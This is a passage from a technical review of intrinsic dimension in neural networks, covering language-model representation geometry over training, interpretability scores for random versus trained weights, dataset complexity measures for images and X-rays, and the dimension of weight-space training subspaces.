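Across the eight datasets, the component count correlated with compressed size at 0.86 or more in seven of the nine models. The exceptions were two small Pythia models. The correlation was negative in the 160-million-parameter one, where a few units with huge activations accounted for most of the variance. TwoNN's correlations with compressed size were between −0.36 and 0.05. TwoNN is still sensitive to surface complexity, but more free choices and shuffling change it in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel.

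Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the sentences and neighbour-based dimension reflects their meaning. But their shuffling also changed how many sentences share a last word. The original sentences all end in one of 50 job names, with about 200 sentences per name. After shuffling, they can end in any of more than 600 words, and only about a dozen sentences share each of most of these words. Osman and colleagues found that when a point's neighbours share its last word, spreading the same number of passages over more last words lowers the estimate. The change in last words could therefore explain some of the fall in TwoNN. Measuring only the shuffled sentences that still end in one of the 50 job names would show how much.

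Cheng and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because they cut their ordinary passages without regard to sentence boundaries, so the ordinary and shuffled passages ended in a similar mixture of tokens. Their result is therefore better evidence that destroying meaning lowers neighbour estimates.

The evidence for the linear half of the conclusion is mostly the 99% count, which is very sensitive to directions with little variance. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, which was lower than the TwoNN estimate. The flat rectangle example showed that this can happen, but they thought it was impossible for a linear measure and so did not interpret the ratio.

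The two measures also respond differently to width. Among the Pythia models, each additional 1,000 units per layer raised the number of components by about 460 for the freest sentences and 810 for natural text, but raised the TwoNN estimate by only about 2. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak TwoNN dimension of about 19 to 22 in all six of its models, whose widths ranged from 768 to 2,048.

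### What the untrained model looks like

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its 143,000 training steps. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Gride estimate rose in every layer during training, and the peak became more pronounced. They describe the peak as absent from untrained models, but the earliest checkpoint they list is from step 512. For two of the three text collections, they also used a neighbour rank of 4 at that step and 32 or 64 later.

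Step 512 may be a misleading starting point because the model has already changed a great deal by then, and its dimension may be well below that of the random network it started from. Lee and colleagues saw the TwoNN dimension of three Pythia models fall sharply before about step 1,000, then diverge across layers. The component count went through a similar transition. Both changes occurred even on shuffled text, and scores on language and reasoning tests began to improve at about the same time.

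Even with random weights, both measures gave higher values for datasets whose sentences had more free choices, so this ordering alone isn't evidence that a model has learned grammar. During training, the gap in TwoNN between the freest and most restricted versions shrank greatly for shuffled sentences around step 1,000, while for ordinary sentences it settled at about 25.

Training can lower effective rank in nearly all layers relative to random weights, whereas Cheng and colleagues' Gride estimates rise in all layers relative to step 512. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two 28-layer transformers trained on time series, one starting from random weights and the other from a trained language model. The random network's variance was initially spread almost evenly over all directions, but its effective rank soon collapsed in nearly every layer. The language model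 was already compressed, and its effective rank fell further in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

A simple calculation suggests that the random baseline also depends on the last words. Suppose each last word has its own random activation vector and the preceding words have no effect. With $V$ equally common last words, and $V$ far below the layer's width, the effective rank after centring is close to $V-1$, which is 49 for the 50 job names and 199 for 200 different words. In a real untrained transformer, the context has some effect because attention mixes in earlier tokens, but activations from different texts can still spread out even if rank collapses within each text.

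### Expansion and compression during training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of the last layer as OLMo-2 and Pythia models trained. The rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still increasing, and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold before falling again. Intermediate layers followed the same sequence. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so the loss curve doesn't show these reversals. The initial collapse resembles the early dip that Lee and colleagues saw, which suggests that the learning-rate schedule may contribute to that dip.

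During expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data. This match levelled off once compression began, and most of the model's improvement in answering trivia questions came during compression. These are correlations over training time, and many other things change as a model trains.

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear classifier. Common classes separated first, the representation expanded, and rare classes then shared the directions already in use. The final compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for every class. Language models have unequal token frequencies and fewer dimensions than tokens, so the structure of the prediction task could by itself cause some of the compression.

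After compression, Pythia-1B still relied on more than a few directions. It answered 83.8% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. Keeping only its ten strongest principal components cut this to 22.5%, about the level of guessing, and keeping 50 gave 31.8%. Removing only the top ten barely changed its accuracy. By contrast, the ResNet-18 that Yadav tested on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy with nine components, because it had only ten classes to separate.

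*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also describes expansion followed by slow compression, using a measure based on information theory. It found that models below 7 billion parameters struggled to compress late in training, but Li and colleagues saw their full sequence even in models below 1 billion. The difference in measures may explain the disagreement.

Later tuning can raise or lower the effective dimension. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, effective rank rose during training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. On competition mathematics, the model was more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts after reinforcement learning, but the earlier version was more likely to solve it within 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the model with compressed representations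 explores fewer kinds of solution, but one sequence of tuning stages can't show whether the lower dimension causes this.

### Readable features from random weights

Dimension measures how many directions a model uses but not what they represent. To find out what they represent, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it, and score the description by how well it identifies the activating tokens.

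Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its original random weights and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. Another control used the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance.

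Heap and colleagues found that the features themselves differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't increase with depth, so many features responded to one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets a high score, even if the network has learned nothing.

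Random weights can preserve such features because the input already contains them. If $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features with few active at once, a random layer $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. The same features are active along new directions, and a sparse autoencoder can find them again. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations they seemed to preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure. Heap and colleagues claim that high average scores aren't enough to prove that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't claim that there is nothing more to find.

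The experiment also shows why the choice of control matters. With only the random-input control, researchers would have found a large gap and might have credited it to learning, even though random weights with consistent inputs could produce similar scores. The choice of random weights matters too, because on several measures, random networks whose weights matched the trained model's mean and variance resembled it more closely than the original random network did. Comparing the trained model with the original random network shows the overall effect of training, and comparing it with the matched networks helps separate learned structure from a change in the size of the weights.

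## Measuring the complexity of the data directly

A trained network's activations depend on its weights as well as its data, so researchers have also tried to measure the data directly. A classification dataset can be complex in how its inputs vary and in how the label depends on the input. Either kind of complexity can be high while the other is low, and neither can be inferred from a low dimension at the end of a trained network.

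### A simple rule for complex inputs, and the reverse

Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is the sign of the first number. The inputs have a participation ratio and an intrinsic dimension of 1,000, but the label depends on only one coordinate, and the boundary between the classes is flat. Now suppose each input is a random point on a 100 × 100 chequerboard, and its label is the colour of the square it lands on. These inputs have only two dimensions, but the boundary has to separate 10,000 squares.

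A two-class network that fits either task can end with a participation ratio near 1, the two-class limit under neural collapse. The final ratio therefore doesn't distinguish the tasks.

Both tasks can take a lot of data to learn. On the chequerboard, a learner that doesn't know the pattern needs an example in nearly every square. With 10,000 random examples, about 37% of the squares have none, and covering all of them takes about 98,000 on average. For the Gaussian inputs, a simple linear classifier multiplies each input by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the average as its weights. With $n$ examples, the first weight is about 0.8, and the other 999 contain only noise, with a combined length of about $\sqrt{999/n}$. The error rate is then

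$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sqrt{999/n}}{0.8},$$

or 12% with 10,000 examples and 4% with 100,000.

Prior knowledge makes both tasks much easier. A learner that knows that only one coordinate matters could pick it out with about 100 examples, because that coordinate's average would be about 0.8 and the largest of the others about 0.3. A learner that expects a chequerboard only has to find the size and colouring of the squares.

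### The dimension of standard image sets

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum likelihood estimator to the pixels of well-known datasets. The SVHN dataset in the table contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Dimension, 3 neighbours | Dimension, 20 neighbours | Best test accuracy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
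| MNIST | 7 | 13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN | 9 | 19 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 | 88.55% |

Accuracy tends to be lower for datasets with a higher dimension, but CIFAR-100 is an exception. Its dimension is slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10, yet the best classifier made about ten times as many errors on it. The dimension estimate doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't reflect that CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten.

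The ranking also depends on the estimator. In the same paper, TwoNN gave 15 for MNIST, 11 for CIFAR-10, 9 for CIFAR-100 and 7 for SVHN, which would make handwritten digits the most complex of the four. Pope and colleagues say that this contradicts intuition. They also tested the estimators on artificial images with at most ten dimensions, where the maximum likelihood estimates came out near ten and TwoNN's were far too high. If they had rejected TwoNN only because of its ranking, the expected ranking would not be evidence for the estimator they kept, since they would have chosen that estimator for producing it.

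### Images with a chosen dimension

The artificial images came from BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a realistic picture. Pope and colleagues fixed most of the numbers at zero and let the rest vary. BigGAN's layers are Lipschitz, so the true dimension of the images can't exceed the number of free inputs.

They generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more training images to reach the same error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with 128 free inputs, made little difference. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of real datasets, because the number of classes, the breeds and the generator stay the same.

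On the same images, the estimator did poorly in high dimensions. With 10,000 basenji pictures and 20 neighbours, it estimated the dimension of pictures with 16, 32, 64 and 128 free inputs as 19, 28, 32 and 31, respectively. The estimate of 43 for ImageNet may therefore be much too low.

More free inputs may also complicate the boundary between the breeds, for example by adding poses and lighting in which the dogs look alike. The other experiments in the paper have a similar problem. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 raised both its dimension and the number of images needed, but noise also hides the objects. Shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing printed letters had the same two effects, but also gave the classifier more forms of each letter to recognise.

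*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) reuses the method with ten dog breeds and 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. At every setting, accuracy on new images was highest at an intermediate strength of feature learning, so the error depends on how the network trains as well as on the images.

### Varying the boundary separately

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, varied the boundary and the dimension independently. Their "entanglement" is roughly the number of connected flat pieces needed to separate two classes. The Gaussian task above needs one piece, and the chequerboard needs many.

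Kienitz and colleagues trained networks to separate two intertwined spirals, which they wound more tightly to increase the entanglement. To raise the dimension, they added random coordinates unrelated to the label, then rotated the whole dataset to spread the information about the label across the coordinates. They counted the training examples a network needed to reach a set accuracy. For loosely wound spirals, each extra dimension raised that number by at most one or two, which wasn't statistically significant. For the two tightest settings, each extra dimension raised it by about 16 and 33, respectively.

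In another experiment, the boundary was a staircase. Each extra dimension added about three examples when the staircase had one step and nearly eight when it had five. Extra dimensions therefore mattered even for the simplest boundary, as in the Gaussian task. The gap between the classes may explain why the loose spirals did not show this effect.

Kienitz and colleagues found a similar interaction in photographs of house numbers (8 against 9) and of cats and dogs. When they used all the original images, adding as many as 150 dimensions of noise increased the number of examples needed. The increase was no longer significant after they replaced the 90% of images nearest the boundary with noisy copies of images farther from it.

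They conclude that entanglement matters more than dimension, but this comparison depends on the units, since one unit of spiral rotation has no natural equivalent in dimensions. Their evidence that the two interact is stronger. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 come in the same order whether we rank them by entanglement or by Pope and colleagues' estimates of dimension, which also weakens the evidence from real datasets.

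### X-rays and photographs

Medical images show the same problem on a practical task. In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of seven sets of X-rays and other scans, then trained networks on a two-class diagnosis for each. Across the medical sets, accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points for every ten extra dimensions. Across sets of photographs it fell by 7.5 points, though that figure comes from only four datasets.

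The dimension didn't predict which kind of image would be harder to classify. Sets of knee X-rays (dimension 13), bone and joint X-rays (14) and chest X-rays (20) were harder than pairs of ImageNet classes, although ImageNet's dimension is 43. When Konz and colleagues changed the diagnosis for three of the medical sets, for example from fluid around the lungs to fluid in them, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 12 points per ten dimensions instead of about 20.

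To explain the gap, Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, added a measure of the labelling rule called label sharpness:

$$\hat K=\max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\|x_j-x_k\|},$$

where $x_j$ is an image and $y_j$ its label, 0 or 1. The numerator is 1 for images with different labels and 0 otherwise, so label sharpness is one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels. They computed it from 1,000 images at a time. It was about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for medical images and $1\times10^{-4}$ for photographs, so the closest pair with different labels was about 2.5 times closer in the medical sets. This makes sense, since a small tumour can change the diagnosis while leaving most of the scan the same.

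### Why error should depend on both

Label sharpness enters a formula for the error on new images. Suppose a network fits every training image, and a new image lies at distance $r$ from the nearest one. Between the two images, the true label can change by at most $K_{\mathcal F}\,r$ and the network's output by at most $K_f\,r$, where $K_{\mathcal F}$ and $K_f$ are their Lipschitz constants. The output for the new image is therefore wrong by at most $(K_{\mathcal F}+K_f)\,r$. With $N$ training images on a $d$-dimensional surface, $r$ shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Konz and Mazurowski argue that $K_f$ approaches $K_{\mathcal F}$ when there is enough data, so the test loss $L$ satisfies

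$$L\lesssim c\,K_{\mathcal F}\,N^{-1/d}$$

for some constant $c$. Halving $r$ takes 1,024 times as many images in ten dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. *IdEst* (2026) uses the same relation to assess networks trained without labels, but replaces the standard estimators of $d$ because of their limitations.

The formula is an upper limit and doesn't predict actual losses well. Konz and Mazurowski trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays, which both have dimensions of about 15 to 17, with 1,000 images and then with 9,250. If the loss followed the formula exactly, it would fall by 12 to 14%, but it fell by 69 to 89% on CIFAR-10 and by 10 to 43% on the X-rays. The ratio between the two datasets' losses should also stay the same as $N$ grows. With 1,000 images, the X-ray loss was 0.7 to 2.5 times the CIFAR-10 loss, depending on the network, but with 9,250 it was 3.5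 to 7.3 times as high.

Including label sharpness improved the fit to the losses from all 11 datasets for all six networks. But label sharpness differs systematically between medical images and photographs, so any other property that differs in the same way might improve the fit too. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that they can't establish label sharpness as the cause.

Label sharpness also depends on how similar the images are, not just on how they are labelled. X-rays of the same body part look alike whatever the diagnosis, so the smallest distance between images with different labels is small. Recomputing label sharpness with shuffled labels would show how much of the difference comes from the labelling rule.

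A better test compares two diagnoses on the same collection of brain scans. Label sharpness was $2.1\times10^{-4}$ for detecting any bleeding and $1.45\times10^{-4}$ for detecting one type, so the narrower task should be easier. All six networks were more accurate on it, at 80 to 85% compared with 73 to 76%. Two of the six had a higher loss on it according to Konz and Mazurowski's table, although their text says the loss was lower for every network. The test supports the idea that the labelling rule matters, but it involves only one pair of tasks.

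### What the peak inside a network tracks

Trained networks tend to form higher-dimensional representations when the images themselves have higher dimension. For the same 11 datasets and six networks, *Pre-processing and Compression* compares the dimension of the raw images with the highest dimension reached in any layer. The correlation was 0.89, and the peak was roughly twice the dimension of the images. The average peak was 39 for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, 14 for MNIST and 6 for prostate scans. Every task had two classes, so the number of classes can't explain these differences.

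The doubling can't be a rise in true dimension, by Schulte and Rügamer's theorem. The correlation may not require training, since the estimate in an untrained VGG-16 stays close to the estimate for the images themselves. Still, the peak seems to depend on the inputs in a way that the collapsed last layer does not. It may also depend on the labelling rule, since Farrell's networks expanded their inputs when separating the classes required a curved boundary.

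On average, the peak came 57% of the way through the network for photographs and 35% for medical images. The paper suggests that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, but it didn't test this by changing the labels on the same images.

### Counting directions in weight space

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured difficulty by how much freedom a network's weights need during training. They start from random weights $\theta_0$ and allow only changes of the form

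$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $d$ columns and $z$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers. They increase $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. The smallest $d$ that works is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that network.

In the paper's simplest example, 1,000 parameters form ten groups of 100, and each group has to add up to a given number. This imposes only ten constraints, so ten random directions are enough to reach a solution.

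| Task | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 750 | 290 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 750 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | 190,000 | — |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 2,900 |

Random labels raise this measure about 250-fold on the same images, so it responds strongly to the labelling rule. For random labels, Li and colleagues used accuracy on the training images.

The shuffled pixels show that difficulty also depends on the learner. As with FashionMNIST, a fixed shuffle of the pixels mainly affects the convolutional network, which then needs almost five times as many directions. It therefore has the easier task on ordinary digits but the harder one on shuffled digits.

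The measure is fairly stable within one type of network. Across 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of directions varied by a factor of only 1.33, even though the total number of weights varied by a factor of 24.

However, a simple rule can require many random directions. For example, a linear classifier for the Gaussian task has 1,000 weights, all starting at zero. The ideal weights point along the first coordinate, and the best approximation within $d$ random directions makes an angle of about $\arccos\sqrt{d/1000}$ with them. The error rate is this angle divided by $\pi$, so 90% accuracy takes about 905 random directions. If training could adjust only the first weight, one direction would be enough.

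*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the number of directions needed for training to succeed depends on the starting point. The formula uses the curvature of the loss near a solution and the distance and direction from the starting weights to that solution. Two tasks with the same curvature and distance can need different numbers of directions if the solution lies along steep directions in one and flat directions in the other. In experiments on image and language models, the change from failure to success was sharp, but the number of directions at which it happened depended on the training procedure.

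### The same problems, from 13 parameters to billions

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the count can vary for a single set of problems. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on school-level maths word problems. They kept the problems the same but gave the model 14 different forms of solution to imitate, such as bare answers, short explanations and computer programs. For each form, they found the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached a common accuracy on the training problems, using low-rank updates to the weight matrices instead of random directions.

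The model needed about 1.5 million trainable parameters when the solutions were programs that a computer ran, 3.9 million with short explanations, and 5.2 billion with answers alone. (The last figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank update has more parameters than the matrix it changes.) Forms that needed fewer parameters also led to better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Accuracy correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.82, with how well the model could predict each word of the solutions before training. Longer solutions are more complex outputs, but they can break the step from question to answer into parts that are easier to learn.

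The training method can change the count even more. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used the same problems with Qwen2.5-7B, which already solved 76% of them. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, raised this to 91% by adjusting only 13 parameters. Training the model to imitate worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Larger models also needed smaller updates.

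The 13 parameters measure how much Qwen still had to change, so they don't show that maths word problems are far easier than recognising handwritten digits, which took 290 directions. Qwen had already learned to read and do arithmetic, and may have seen similar problems during its original training, while Li and colleagues' network started from random weights.
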